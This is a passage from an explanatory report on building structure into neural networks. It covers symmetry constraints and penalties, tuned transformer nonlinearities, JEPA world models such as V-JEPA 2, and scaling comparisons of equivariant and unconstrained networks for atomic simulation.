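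Training with a penalty minimises the ordinary loss plus a weight λ times the model's violation of the symmetry. A large λ pushes the model close to exact symmetry, while a small one lets it depart from symmetry where that fits the data better. *Relaxed Equivariance via Multitask Learning* (2024) reports that networks trained this way matched or beat constrained networks and were up to 10 times faster to run and 2.5 times faster to train. The weight usually needs tuning by hand. *Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization* (2025) proposes a training method that adjusts the pressure towards symmetry automatically and uses it to detect where the data break the assumed symmetry.

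A known equation can encode more detailed knowledge than a symmetry. To predict the path of a ball, for example, a program can calculate the effect of gravity and leave only air resistance to a network. The network then has less to learn, and its errors do limited damage. How the two parts are combined determines which physical laws the prediction is guaranteed to obey. If the network supplies only a drag force that opposes the motion, that force can never speed the ball up, but if the network can add any correction to the final position, the combined prediction need not obey the laws of motion.

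An exact constraint makes most sense when a symmetry is certain and small violations would accumulate, as they can in a long simulation. A penalty or data augmentation is safer when the symmetry is only approximate.

### Tuning a transformer to its task

All four options require someone to know the relevant structure. Damien Teney and his colleagues tested whether transformers could benefit from a different inductive bias that nobody had specified in advance.

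In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) changed a small part of the transformer, its nonlinearities. These are normally fixed curves that a network applies between its multiplications and additions, and without them much of the network would collapse into a single linear formula. They replaced the standard curves with adjustable ones made of short straight segments. They trained several networks in parallel on one task, all sharing the same curves, and set aside part of the data for adjusting the curves alone. Then they froze the curves and trained new networks from scratch. The new networks inherited no other parameters, so any improvement came from a better inductive bias.

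The team tested two-layer networks on eight small algorithmic tasks, including balancing parentheses, copying a sequence, adding four-digit numbers and evaluating nested arithmetic. On addition and nested arithmetic, the tuned networks learned two to three times faster than standard transformers. They also made better predictions on new examples of nested arithmetic, and their results varied less between runs on several tasks. On the copying task, where the networks trained on sequences of at most 10 items and were tested on sequences of 16 to 20, tuning improved the results but did not solve the problem.

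Curves tuned for one task helped mainly on similar tasks, such as addition with the digits reversed, and many did worse than the standard design on other tasks. The standard transformer appears to work acceptably on all these tasks but to be the best choice for few of them.

The gains were much smaller on ordinary language. The team tuned curves on a small model, then used them in larger models, with 91 million to 162 million parameters, trained on web text. The curves made almost no difference in the smallest of these and lowered the loss from 3.72 to 3.68 in the largest. The largest model took almost three times as long to train with the exact curves, but a smooth approximation kept most of the benefit and added about 4% to the training time.

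The follow-up, *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), trained more than 6,000 language models of 40 million to 120 million parameters. It used seven datasets: four of English text, two of computer code and one of school mathematics questions. Each tuned design passed on only 128 numbers describing two curves. Tuning helped on every dataset. Curves tuned on English usually worked well on other English text and on code, but curves tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard ones on both.

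Tuning helped more on narrower tasks. It raised accuracy by 1.3% for a single model trained on all types of mathematics question, and by 3.5% to 7.5% for models trained on one type each. Scrambling the order of the text before tuning produced curves that worked very poorly, so the useful curves must reflect more than how often each word appears. Tuning also improved networks that were left mostly untrained. With almost everything frozen at its random starting values, a standard four-layer model scored 22.3% on a set of mathematics questions, and a tuned one scored 39.5%.

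Teney and colleagues write in the first paper that the effects may vanish with more data, and in the second that whether scaling would eliminate the benefits is an open question. In the mathematics tests, the advantage lasted through modest increases in data and depth, but these models are still tiny compared with commercial ones. The second study also mostly measured how well the models predicted text and did not test broader abilities.

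The experiments are good evidence that better inductive biases than the transformer's exist for particular tasks. They are weaker evidence for designing those biases by hand, because a training process found the curves and nobody can yet explain exactly why they work. That result is consistent with Sutton's view that researchers should build in methods of discovery. Teney and colleagues suggest combining several specialised learning mechanisms in one general model rather than building a separate model for every subject.

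### When a correct constraint makes training harder

In a 2025 essay, Cranmer argued that a correct constraint may still hurt a neural network by making gradient training (the usual adjustment of parameters in small steps) harder. The constraint rules out wrong answers, but it also rules out some of the paths training could take to the right one. An unconstrained network may be able to get around an obstacle that stops a constrained one, even if both could represent the same solution.

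This would explain why, according to *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation* (2026), unconstrained models sometimes train more stably and perform better than equivariant ones, even on tasks where the symmetry holds.

Xie and Smidt (2025) proved in *A Tale of Two Symmetries* that such obstacles can exist. If two neurons in a network come to have identical weights, they receive identical updates and stay identical. In some equivariant networks, the settings at which this happens form a wall through the space of allowed parameters. Training that starts on the wrong side cannot cross it and settles on a poor solution. Xie and Smidt demonstrated this with a two-layer network with five inputs, on a problem they had constructed to have a perfect equivariant solution. When they removed the equivariance constraint from a stuck network, it moved away from symmetry for a while, then reached a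 perfect solution that was symmetric again, with its neurons arranged differently.

This clearly demonstrates the mechanism, but only in networks small enough to train on a laptop. The proof covers one family of equivariant networks, and removing the constraint helped only in some cases. These results do not show how often large models get stuck this way.

A practical remedy is to loosen the constraint temporarily. In *Improving Equivariant Model Training via Constraint Relaxation*, Pertigkiozoglou and Chatzipantazis (2024) added an unconstrained part to each layer and gradually suppressed it during training, so that the final model was equivariant. This improved several existing architectures, although Xie and Smidt describe the gains as often small. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) points out that a model that keeps the unconstrained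 part after training is no longer equivariant in use.

Some of the difficulty comes from the training algorithm. Manolache and Niepert write in *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) that this line of research has almost ignored it. They studied Adam, the usual algorithm for training equivariant networks. An equivariant layer has separate blocks of weights for numbers, vectors and other types of quantity, and Adam can change some blocks much more than others in a single step. A step size that suits one block may then be too small or too large for another. In their test, this mismatch grew as they widened the equivariant network but stayed nearly constant in a comparable ordinary network.

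They corrected it by giving every block's update the same size. In a test where networks predicted a quantity unaffected by rotation from 16 random points in space, the correction cut the widest network's loss from 0.230 to 0.178, and further tuning of Adam's settings cut it to 0.121. The narrowest network barely improved. The correction also generally helped on real molecular data, with the symmetry fully intact. At least part of the problem therefore lies in training methods, which developers can change without giving up the constraint.

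Hardware may also explain why unconstrained models succeed. The blogger chaitjo argues in *Equivariance is dead, long live equivariance?* that transformers do well at generating molecules because they run efficiently on current chips and so get many more training steps for the same compute. They often learn approximate symmetry during training. If the hardware explanation is right, an unconstrained model can outperform an equivariant one even when the constraint doesn't hinder learning, and faster equivariant layers would narrow the gap.

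The evidence on Cranmer's argument is therefore mixed. Constraints can trap a small network, but the equivariant transformer still did better in the rigid-body experiments by Brehmer and colleagues. The benefit of the symmetry outweighed any difficulty in training, at least on that problem and when compute is measured in number of operations.

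## The case for changing what the model learns from

Some researchers accept large, fairly standard neural networks but think developers are training them on the wrong task. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, wants models to predict an abstract summary of what happens next instead of every word or pixel. Richard Sutton wants them to learn from the results of their own actions. Ilya Sutskever is less specific about a replacement but thinks finding a better way to train models now matters more than scaling up the current one.

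### Predicting summaries instead of pixels

LeCun grants that language models are getting very good at writing code, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, but he does not think they will lead to human-level intelligence. He thinks they lack a world model, which he describes in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) as something that enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions".

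One way to build a world model is to train a network to predict the next frames of a video, pixel by pixel. LeCun objects that much of what a camera records is unpredictable. Suppose a ball rolls steadily past a leaf that flips at random between two positions, −1 and +1. The best single guess for the leaf's next position is 0, which gives a squared error of 1 every time, however large the model is. A language model can represent uncertainty by assigning a probability to every possible next token, but there are far too many possible video frames to list each one with a probability. A video generator can produce one plausible frame, but that frame must still show the leaf in a specific position, even though the position is unpredictable.

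LeCun (2022) proposed an alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in a position paper on autonomous machines. An encoder network turns what the camera sees into a list of numbers, or encoding. A predictor network uses it to predict the encoding of something the model has not seen, such as a hidden part of the picture or the next moment of the video. Training compares the predicted encoding with the real one and adjusts both networks to reduce the error. The encoder can therefore lower the error by leaving out the leaf and keeping the ball, whose movement is predictable.

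An easier way to lower the error is to give every video the same encoding, which makes prediction perfect but the encoding useless. Researchers call this failure collapse, and much of the work on JEPAs has gone into preventing it.

### How to prevent collapse

The best-known JEPA for video is Meta's V-JEPA 2, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) describe in *V-JEPA 2*. During training, it predicts the encodings of hidden patches of a clip from the visible patches. The correct encodings come from a second copy of the encoder, which receives the whole clip. This copy's parameters are a slow-moving average of the main encoder's and are not adjusted directly by the training error. Updating the copy this way makes it harder for the two encoders to drift towards producing the same encoding for every input. The procedure works in practice, but Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out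 in *LeWorldModel* that the theory behind it is still limited and that it does not in general minimise any well-defined quantity.

Their own model does without the second copy and adds a penalty to the loss:

L = ‖ẑ − z‖² + λG

Here z is the encoding of the next frame and ẑ is the predicted encoding. G measures how far the encodings of many frames depart from a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The shape of a many-dimensional distribution is hard to check directly, so the program projects the encodings onto 1,024 random directions and compares each projection with a bell curve. A constant encoding has no spread, so its penalty is large. In the example of the ball and the leaf, an encoder that outputs a single number could spread out its encodings by recording either object, but only recording the ball also keeps the prediction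 error low.

LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics chip in a few hours. Kuhn, Maes and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of penalty to general video in *LeVJEPA*. Trained on the same clips as V-JEPA 2, their models matched or beat it at three sizes with 5.6 to 20.8 times less compute. They also trained DINOv2, a leading method for still images, on individual frames from the same videos with equal compute. LeVJEPA was nearly as accurate as DINOv2 at recognising objects and almost twice as accurate at recognising motion. Because both methods used the same footage and compute, this is good evidence that the training task matters.

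A JEPA can discard unpredictable detail and still miss facts that a planner needs. LeCun and two colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a JEPA with the Gaussian penalty recovers the true state of the world, such as an object's position and velocity, up to a rotation. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) explains that the true quantities must follow a Gaussian distribution and the data must cover the possible states roughly evenly. In a test with a simulated two-joint arm, the model recovered the joint angles with an R² of about 0.95 (1 would be perfect) when the data covered the states evenly, but R² never exceeded 0.5 when the data came from an arm pursuing goals. This is a problem for robotics because most recordings of useful work show a person or machine pursuing a goal.

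### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

V-JEPA 2's encoder has about 1 billion parameters and learned from more than 1 million hours of internet video, plus a million images. This video does not record a robot's actions, so Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings. The predictor takes the current encoding and a proposed arm movement and predicts the encoding of the next frame. The combined system is called V-JEPA 2-AC.

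To plan, the system encodes the current camera image and a picture of the goal. It then samples hundreds of possible movements, predicts the encoding each would lead to, and measures how far each prediction is from the encoding of the goal. It samples new movements around the best ones and repeats the prediction and comparison, doing this several times. The robot carries out the first movement of the best plan, takes a new image, and plans again.

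The team tested V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a robot policy trained to imitate demonstrations, and Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia. Octo and Cosmos both received further training on recordings from the same robot dataset. The success rates in the table are averages over both laboratories for Octo and V-JEPA 2-AC, but come from one laboratory for Cosmos.

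| Task | Octo | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 0% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 20% | 25% |
| Move a cup to a new place | 15% | 0% | 80% |
| Move a box to a new place | 10% | 0% | 65% |

The comparison with Cosmos is the most relevant to LeCun's argument. V-JEPA 2-AC, which predicts encodings, was both faster and more useful for control. Cosmos has 7 billion parameters and learned from 20 million hours of video, about 20 times as much as V-JEPA 2. It took four minutes to choose each movement, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many candidates.

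However, each laboratory ran only ten trials per task, and the team adapted the rival systems itself. It knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so a specialist might have got better results from it. The researchers also helped V-JEPA 2-AC by trying several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked and, for the moving tasks, by supplying pictures of two intermediate stages. The results show that a model trained on a great deal of video can learn to control a robot in short tasks from very little robot data, but not that it can plan long ones.

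*V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, March 2026) reports that the successor model's success rate in grasping is 20 percentage points higher than V-JEPA 2-AC's. The new model has up to 2 billion parameters, and its training set grew from 22 million to 163 million images and videos, according to TechTalks' *Why Meta's V-JEPA 2.1 model is a massive step forward* (2026). The training task also changed. V-JEPA 2 was graded only on hidden patches, so it did not have to represent exactly where visible objects were, while V-JEPA 2.1 is graded on visible patches as well. TechTalks links the better grasping to a better sense of depth, since earlier models often closed the gripper too soon. On a standard test of recognising motion, where depth matters less, the score rose only from 77.3% to 77.7%. This suggests that the new training task accounts for much of the improvement in grasping,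 although the team changed the scale at the same time.

V-JEPA 2's encodings also help ordinary robot policies. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) found that a policy using them beat the baseline with one fifth of the demonstrations in a real-world task of putting a bowl on a plate.

### Learning from consequences

Sutton thinks an agent should learn mainly by acting, while LeCun's encoder learns mostly by watching. He told Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025), that language models learn to predict what a person would say, whereas a world model has to predict what will happen. An agent that acts can compare its prediction with the result and correct itself. It also has a goal, expressed as a reward, that determines whether an action was good. Sutton sees no equivalent in a language model, because nothing in its training on text defines the right thing to say.

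Reward is a small part of what such an agent learns from. Sutton's design also includes a transition model, which predicts what each action will lead to and learns from everything the agent observes. He and LeCun largely agree on this point. Sutton adds that the world is too big for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance, so the agent has to keep learning during use.

Richard Sutton does not regard language models as a clean example of his essay "The Bitter Lesson", though many people cite it in their favour. The models use enormous amounts of computation, but people wrote their training data, so the supply is limited. Sutton expects systems that gather their own data through experience to overtake them. He points to AlphaZero, which improved on the Go program AlphaGo by learning entirely from its own games. If that happens, language models will have been overtaken in the same way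 as the old chess programs that relied on human expertise.

Patel replies that developers can do both. A model that has imitated people gets some answers right from the start, which gives reinforcement learning something to reward. Sutton concedes that nothing rules this out in principle, but he thinks that in practice researchers become attached to the human-knowledge approach and lose to those who aren't. He admits he is speculating about the reason. When Patel mentions the models that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton answers that mathematics is different, because a program can compute the consequences of a step, while the consequences of a physical action have to be learned.

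Language models trained with reinforcement learning have since achieved groundbreaking results in mathematics, which supports Patel's position in that field. Sutton's distinction still matters in other fields, because a computer can check a proof attempt quickly and try again thousands of times, while each attempt with a robot or a laboratory experiment takes much longer.

### Sutskever's age of research

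Sutskever argues that models learn less from each example than people do. He told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data used in pretraining and knows much less, but would not make some of the mistakes that models make. Sutskever compares current models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and says that another student who does well after 100 hours will probably have the better career.

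He says the age of scaling ran from about 2020 to 2025, and he doubts that another hundredfold increase would transform what models can do. He thinks ideas are the scarce resource. In terms of the scaling law, he is looking for a method with a smaller data penalty, through either a lower B or a higher β. Such a method would matter most in fields where nobody can collect a hundred times more data.

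Events in 2026 support only half of this. Research was valuable, since OpenAI gives it part of the credit for the faster fall in its models' loss. But it improved pretraining on text, the method Sutskever expected to run short of data.

### A dispute about objectives and data

Defenders of scaling can accept most of these criticisms. A scaling law describes one training task on one kind of data, and LeCun and Sutton are arguing for a different task and different data, not for small models. V-JEPA 2 is a transformer, and it improved with scale. Assran and colleagues measured its average accuracy on six image and video recognition tests. Increasing the training data from 2 million to 22 million videos added 1.0 point, increasing the model from 300 million to 1 billion parameters added 1.5, and training longer added 0.8. In a separate test, selecting better clips from one large collection of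 YouTube videos added 1.4 points, more than the elevenfold increase in data.

LeCun's latest argument also concerns data. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, reports on an October study in which LeCun and Randall Balestriero conclude that a small model with the right data represents the world better than a language model 660 times its size. This counts against scaling language models as a way to understand the physical world, but not against scaling the small model.

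People already use video generators as world models, which more directly challenges the objection to predicting pixels. Maes and colleagues list several that simulate games such as Minecraft and Counter-Strike closely enough for other programs to learn inside them. Odyssey-3, a newer model from the Californian company Odyssey, learned from internet video, recorded gameplay and physics simulators. Inc. Russia reports that a controller built on it operated several robot arms after training on a few dozen hours of demonstrations. The arms recovered from failed grasps, although the demonstrations contained none. The controller needed about as little robot data as V-JEPA 2-AC, so the poor results from Cosmos in 2025 probably reflect that model and how the team used it, as well as the drawbacks of predicting pixels.

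Some designs combine the two approaches. PAN 2, an open model from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, predicts changes in an internal encoding and then reconstructs the video from it. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) explains that the reconstruction lets developers check predictions against what happened. A pure JEPA does not reconstruct video, so developers cannot check its predictions this way. They also cannot compare its loss with a video generator's, because the JEPA's own encoder determines what it has to predict, so they can judge which is better only by performance on later tasks.

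### What the companies had shown by late 2026

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, before it had a product or a research result of its own, as LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted. Its results since then are research papers, including LeVJEPA, which its staff wrote with university colleagues. V-JEPA 2 and 2.1 came from Meta. AMI Labs plans to build a "universal world model" and to work with manufacturers, robotics firms and biomedical companies. In September its co-founder Michael Rabbat said that the company was still researching and building, and gave no timetable for products, according to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*.

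World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, has products that people can use. It announced Atlas, a transformer trained to generate text, images, video and 3D scenes, in September and released it on November 12. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) shows that the model can produce up to a minute of video along a chosen camera path and can rebuild real places from photographs better than specialised 3D models. The company also found that Atlas improves with more training compute and expects this to continue. One of the company's aims is to help robots plan their actions, but the tools it has released are mostly for designing and exploring scenes. The chipmaker AMD plans to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion.

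Google DeepMind announced at the start of 2025 that it would build "massive generative models that simulate the world", according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. It has since produced Genie 3, which generates environments that users can move through and act in. Genie 3, Atlas and Odyssey-3 all generate the scene itself, which is the approach LeCun rejects, so most of the world models that people could use by late 2026 came from that approach.

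## Does built-in symmetry keep its value as models grow? Evidence from atomic simulation

Rival world models are hard to compare because they learn different tasks from different data. Atomic simulation is a cleaner test of whether to build known structure into a model. Every team predicts the same quantities, physics fixes the symmetries exactly, and one public dataset has more than 100 million examples. Yet studies comparing equivariant and unconstrained networks have reached seemingly contradictory conclusions.

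### Energies and forces

Chemists want to know how molecules move, and materials scientists want to know which crystals are stable. Both questions depend on the energy V of an arrangement of atoms. The force on an atom measures how quickly that energy falls as the atom moves:

f = −∂V/∂r

where r is the atom's position. A program that knows the forces can work out where every atom will be a moment later, and then repeat the calculation. Simulating 100 picoseconds (a ten-billionth of a second) in steps of half a femtosecond takes 200,000 repetitions.

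The usual way to calculate energies and forces is density functional theory, an approximation to quantum mechanics. Its computing time typically grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so doubling the number of atoms makes a calculation take about eight times as long. Researchers therefore use it to label a training set, then train a much faster network to predict the same values from the types and positions of the atoms. Energy errors are in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV), and force errors are in meV per ångström (Å), a unit of length about the width of a hydrogen atom.

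A network can predict only the energy and differentiate it to get the forces. The forces are then consistent with a single energy, so a simulation conserves energy. A network can instead predict the forces directly, which is two to three times faster, but the simulation may then gain or lose energy.

### Which symmetries a model could learn from copies

Shifting a whole atomic system, rotating it, inverting it through a point or renumbering identical atoms does not change its energy. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, estimated how many altered copies of a structure a model would need to learn each symmetry from data augmentation. They assumed that neighbouring copies should differ by about 0.1 Å, roughly the distance over which the energy can change substantially.

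| Symmetry | What the estimate counts | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion | The structure and its inverted form | 2 |
| Rotation | Patches 0.1 Å wide on a sphere of radius 4 Å | About 20,000 |
| Translation | Steps of 0.1 Å in a repeating cell 10 Å wide | About 1,000,000 |
| Permutation | Orderings of 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, or about 3 × 10^32 |

Learning permutation this way is impossible in practice, and so is learning translation for a molecule in open space, which could move any distance. Learning rotation looks feasible, partly because a large dataset already contains similar groups of atoms in many orientations.

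The figure for rotation is probably too low because it includes only the places that one distant atom could occupy. The rest of the structure can also turn about the line to that atom, which at the same resolution gives about 250 orientations for each place, or about 5 million in total. The count alone therefore does not explain why developers build in translation but let models learn rotation from the data.

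A better explanation is the amount of computation needed to build in each symmetry. A network becomes unaffected by translation if it receives the displacements between atoms instead of their positions, and unaffected by renumbering if it adds up the contributions of neighbours. Both add almost no computation, but rotation usually requires special layers that run more slowly.

"Unconstrained" in this field therefore usually means unconstrained with respect to rotation. The unconstrained networks of Bigi and colleagues and of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh have translation and permutation symmetry built in, and they connect only atoms that are close together. Even the simplest transformers in these comparisons ignore the order of the atoms. The dispute is about whether to build in rotational symmetry as well, which takes more computation than the other two.

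### A constant advantage for colliding objects

The rigid-body study by Brehmer and colleagues did not involve atoms, but its task has the same symmetries of rotation, translation and reflection. They simulated 400,000 scenes in which three to ten objects fell and collided. A network received the objects' surfaces at two moments and predicted where they would be at the next. The training budgets ran from 10^16 to 10^19 operations, and the best loss at each budget C followed these curves:

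Unconstrained transformer: L = 1.03 / C^0.268

Equivariant transformer: L = 0.14 / C^0.236

The unconstrained model's error is 2.3 times that of the model with built-in symmetry at the smallest compute budget and 1.8 times at the largest. If these trends continued, the two error curves would meet at about 10^27 operations. But the 95% confidence intervals for the two exponents overlap almost entirely, so the results are consistent with symmetry giving a constant advantage of about two to one.

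When developers divide compute optimally, the scaling law from the first section gives a compute exponent of αβ/(α + β), where α is the exponent for parameters and β the exponent for training data. Equivariance nearly doubled β, from 0.38 to 0.73, but cut α from 0.91 to 0.35, so the two changes roughly cancelled out in the compute exponent.

Brehmer and colleagues offer several possible reasons, one specific to their task. Their equivariant network can represent free flight and falling with very few parameters, so even small versions do well. Reducing the error further requires detecting collisions precisely, which takes many more parameters and benefits less from the network's special operations. If this is right, the advantage may stay constant as much because of collisions as because of symmetry.

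They also found that data augmentation made the unconstrained transformer as data-efficient as the equivariant one only when it trained for thousands of passes over a small dataset. In a single pass over plentiful data, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant model stayed ahead.

### A growing advantage for molecules

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh ran a similar comparison on real atomic data and found that the advantage grew. They trained four kinds of message-passing network, which represent each atom as a list of numbers and repeatedly update that list using information from nearby atoms. Each network made a single pass over 34 million molecules.

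| Network | Treatment of rotation | Data exponent | Parameter exponent | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Learns it from data | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.142 |
| EGNN | Tracks directions as arrows | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.173 |
| GemNet-OC | Uses distances and angles, which rotation leaves unchanged | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.255 |
| eSEN | Tracks arrows and finer directional patterns | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.403 |

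As with colliding objects, the data exponent rises with built-in symmetry. In atomic simulation, the parameter exponent rises too, so it doesn't cancel the gain.

The gap widens as compute grows. The fitted error is 0.928 × C^−0.142 for the unconstrained network and 0.703 × C^−0.403 for eSEN, where C is compute in units of 10^15 operations (petaFLOPs). The ratio of the first to the second is 1.32 × C^0.261, so the unconstrained network's error is about 1.3 times eSEN's at C = 1, 2.4 times at C = 10, 4.4 times at C = 100 and 8 times at C = 1,000.

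Equivariant operations run less efficiently on current chips, so comparing models by operation count could overstate the benefit of equivariance. To check this, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also plotted error against training time on identical hardware. The slopes still became steeper from the unconstrained network to the high-order equivariant one.

They also tried other ways to help the unconstrained network, including training it for 100 passes over only 1% of the molecules. Without rotated copies of the molecules to augment the data, it eventually overfitted and departed from the power law. When they added the copies, its exponent was again about 0.14, but the gap to eSEN kept growing. The rotated copies were about as good as fresh data, but they did not make the network learn faster from each example.

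A penalty for breaking the symmetry did no better. It measured the network's error on five rotated copies of each molecule, so training took about six times as much compute. The data exponent rose slightly, the parameter exponent fell, and the compute exponent did not change.

### What made the slopes steeper

These results are strong evidence that architecture can change a scaling exponent, but weaker evidence that rotational symmetry alone caused the change. GemNet-OC improved faster than EGNN even though it tracks no directions, but it uses groups of four atoms at a time, while the other three networks use pairs. Giving eSEN finer directional patterns also raised its exponent, although every version is exactly equivariant. A richer description of geometry seems to account for part of the gain.

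According to the formula of Tahmasebi and Jegelka, rotational symmetry should barely change the data exponent for molecules this large, which average 27 atoms, because it removes only three dimensions. Yet the exponent more than doubled. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that symmetry may do more than reduce the number of dimensions, and they call for a theory to explain the effect. Alternatively, the networks may differ in important ways besides symmetry.

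The unconstrained network was also a weak example of its kind. At a fixed size of about a million parameters, it got worse as the team added layers, while the equivariant networks they tuned kept improving until they had 12 to 16 layers. Ordinary transformers might have done better, but the team left them out because their training became unstable at larger sizes.

### Why the curves should not be extended

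If the fitted curve holds, the unconstrained network would need about 2 × 10^24 operations to match eSEN's error at C = 1,000. That is roughly four times the compute used to train the language model Chinchilla. Several features of the experiment make this extrapolation unsafe.

The formula assumes that the error can fall to zero. But density functional theory is a numerical calculation, so its labels contain small inconsistencies that no network can predict. These would set a minimum error, which would flatten the better model's curve first. At C = 1 million, the fitted curves give a ratio of 49, but a minimum error of 0.005 on the same scale would reduce it to about 18.

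The experiments were also limited in size and data. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh widened each network until it filled the memory of a single 40-gigabyte graphics chip, and kept the number of layers fixed. They found that model size and data should grow at the same rate, so a thousandfold increase in compute would require about 32 times as many molecules. The confidence intervals for the exponents are narrow (0.141 to 0.143 for the unconstrained network and 0.401 to 0.406 for eSEN), but they only describe how well a line fits the measured points and do not show that the trend continues beyond them.

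Another experiment allows a rough check of the extended curves. At about 10^20 operations, they predict that an unconstrained network will have more than 25 times eSEN's error. A different team trained a plain transformer with about that much compute. Its energy error was slightly lower than a small eSEN model's, and its force error was 1.4 times as large.

### A plain transformer with a billion parameters

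Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, started from the architecture of Llama 2, a language model from Meta. They removed the encoding of token positions and fed in each atom's type and raw coordinates. The model has no list of neighbours and no cutoff distance, so every atom can attend to every other.

They trained it on 4 million randomly rotated molecules in two stages. For the first 10 passes through the data, it predicted positions, forces and energies as tokens, much as a language model predicts words. For the next 60 passes, it predicted energies and forces as ordinary numbers. The table shows its errors, and those of an eSEN model trained on the same data, on molecules with new chemical compositions.

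| | Plain transformer | eSEN |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 billion | 6 million |
| Training compute (operations) | 8.5 × 10^19 | About 10^20 |
| Energy error (meV) | 118 | 130 |
| Force error (meV/Å) | 18.4 | 13.0 |
| Time to process 100 atoms (milliseconds) | 17 | 26 |

The models differ so much in size at similar compute because eSEN uses each parameter many times, for instance once for every pair of neighbouring atoms. The transformer is also faster because it suits current chips and software better.

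The word "competitive" fits the energies better than the forces, where the transformer's error was 41% higher. Simulations depend mostly on forces. Still, a model with almost no built-in physics came much closer than expected from Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's curves.

The transformer also learned some of the structure that engineers usually supply. Kreiman and colleagues measured how attention between atoms changed with distance r. In early layers it fell roughly as 1/r², and most of it stayed within 6 to 12 Å, about the cutoff that designers choose by hand for other models. In later layers it fell more slowly, roughly as 1/r, and reached further for atoms that had few close neighbours, which a fixed cutoff cannot do.

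An experiment with artificial energies makes it less likely that attention's resemblance to the laws of electrostatics is a coincidence. The team gave real molecular shapes energies that depended on distance as 1/r, 1/r² or 1/r⁴, and trained a small transformer on each version. The attention patterns reflected the differences between the three rules, and they came closer to the true exponents as the model and dataset grew.

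The model also largely learned rotational symmetry. The team compared the forces predicted for a rotated molecule with the forces predicted for the original molecule, rotated by the same amount. Their average cosine similarity was above 0.99, where 1 means identical directions and 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees.

### A large unconstrained model on standard benchmarks

Bigi and colleagues built in only some of the usual structure. Their Point-Edge Transformer (PET) connects each atom to its neighbours, like other networks in the field, but applies a standard transformer to those connections and learns rotational symmetry from rotated training examples. The largest version has 730 million parameters and was trained on three collections of calculations on inorganic materials.

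On Matbench Discovery, a benchmark for finding stable crystals, PET scored 0.924 on a measure that penalizes both missed crystals and false alarms. eSEN scored 0.925, and three other leading models scored between 0.906 and 0.921. PET did best on a test of heat conduction, which depends on how a crystal vibrates. Its error was 0.119, compared with 0.125 for the next best model and 0.170 for eSEN.

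The team also trained PET on SPICE, a collection of drug-like molecules, small pieces of protein and water. A version with 190 million parameters had lower energy errors than the large eSEN model on all seven parts of the test set, and lower force errors on five. But a version with 14 million parameters had higher force errors than the small eSEN model on six of the seven parts.

That reversal suggests the unconstrained design gained more from size, contrary to what Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found. But two sizes are too few to establish a slope, and Bigi and colleagues took eSEN's errors from published work instead of training both models under the same conditions. They also developed PET, so they had more reason to tune it.

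Their results on small datasets are more relevant to fields where data are scarce. They took a PET model pretrained on a large collection and adapted it to a dataset more than 1,000 times smaller. Its errors were about half those of the same architecture trained on the small dataset alone. It needed as few as 30 passes through the data to get close to its best performance, compared with 700 or more when trained from scratch. The team attributes this to the model having already learned to handle rotation. A laboratory with few examples can therefore get approximate symmetry by starting from a model trained on someone else's data, as long as a large collection exists for related materials.

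### Why the results differ

The choice of unconstrained network probably explains much of the conflict. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a simple message-passing network, which combines information from pairs of atoms and cannot easily represent the angles between several neighbours. PET compares all the connections around an atom with each other, so it can easily use those angles. The plain transformer can relate any atom in the molecule to any other. Neither PET nor the transformer has rotational symmetry built in, but both can describe geometry more flexibly than the message-passing network.

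Training length also matters. The unconstrained network's 100 passes over 1% of the data used as many examples as one pass over all of it, so the test showed the effect of repeating data, not of training for longer. Kreiman and colleagues trained their transformer on about 280 million examples, counting repeats, which is eight times as many as in that test. PET made 300 passes over SPICE, three times as many as eSEN. Each PET pass took less compute, and Bigi and colleagues infer from the models' speeds that both needed about the same total. Unconstrained models seem to need more training to learn the symmetry, but their lower compute per pass can often offset this.

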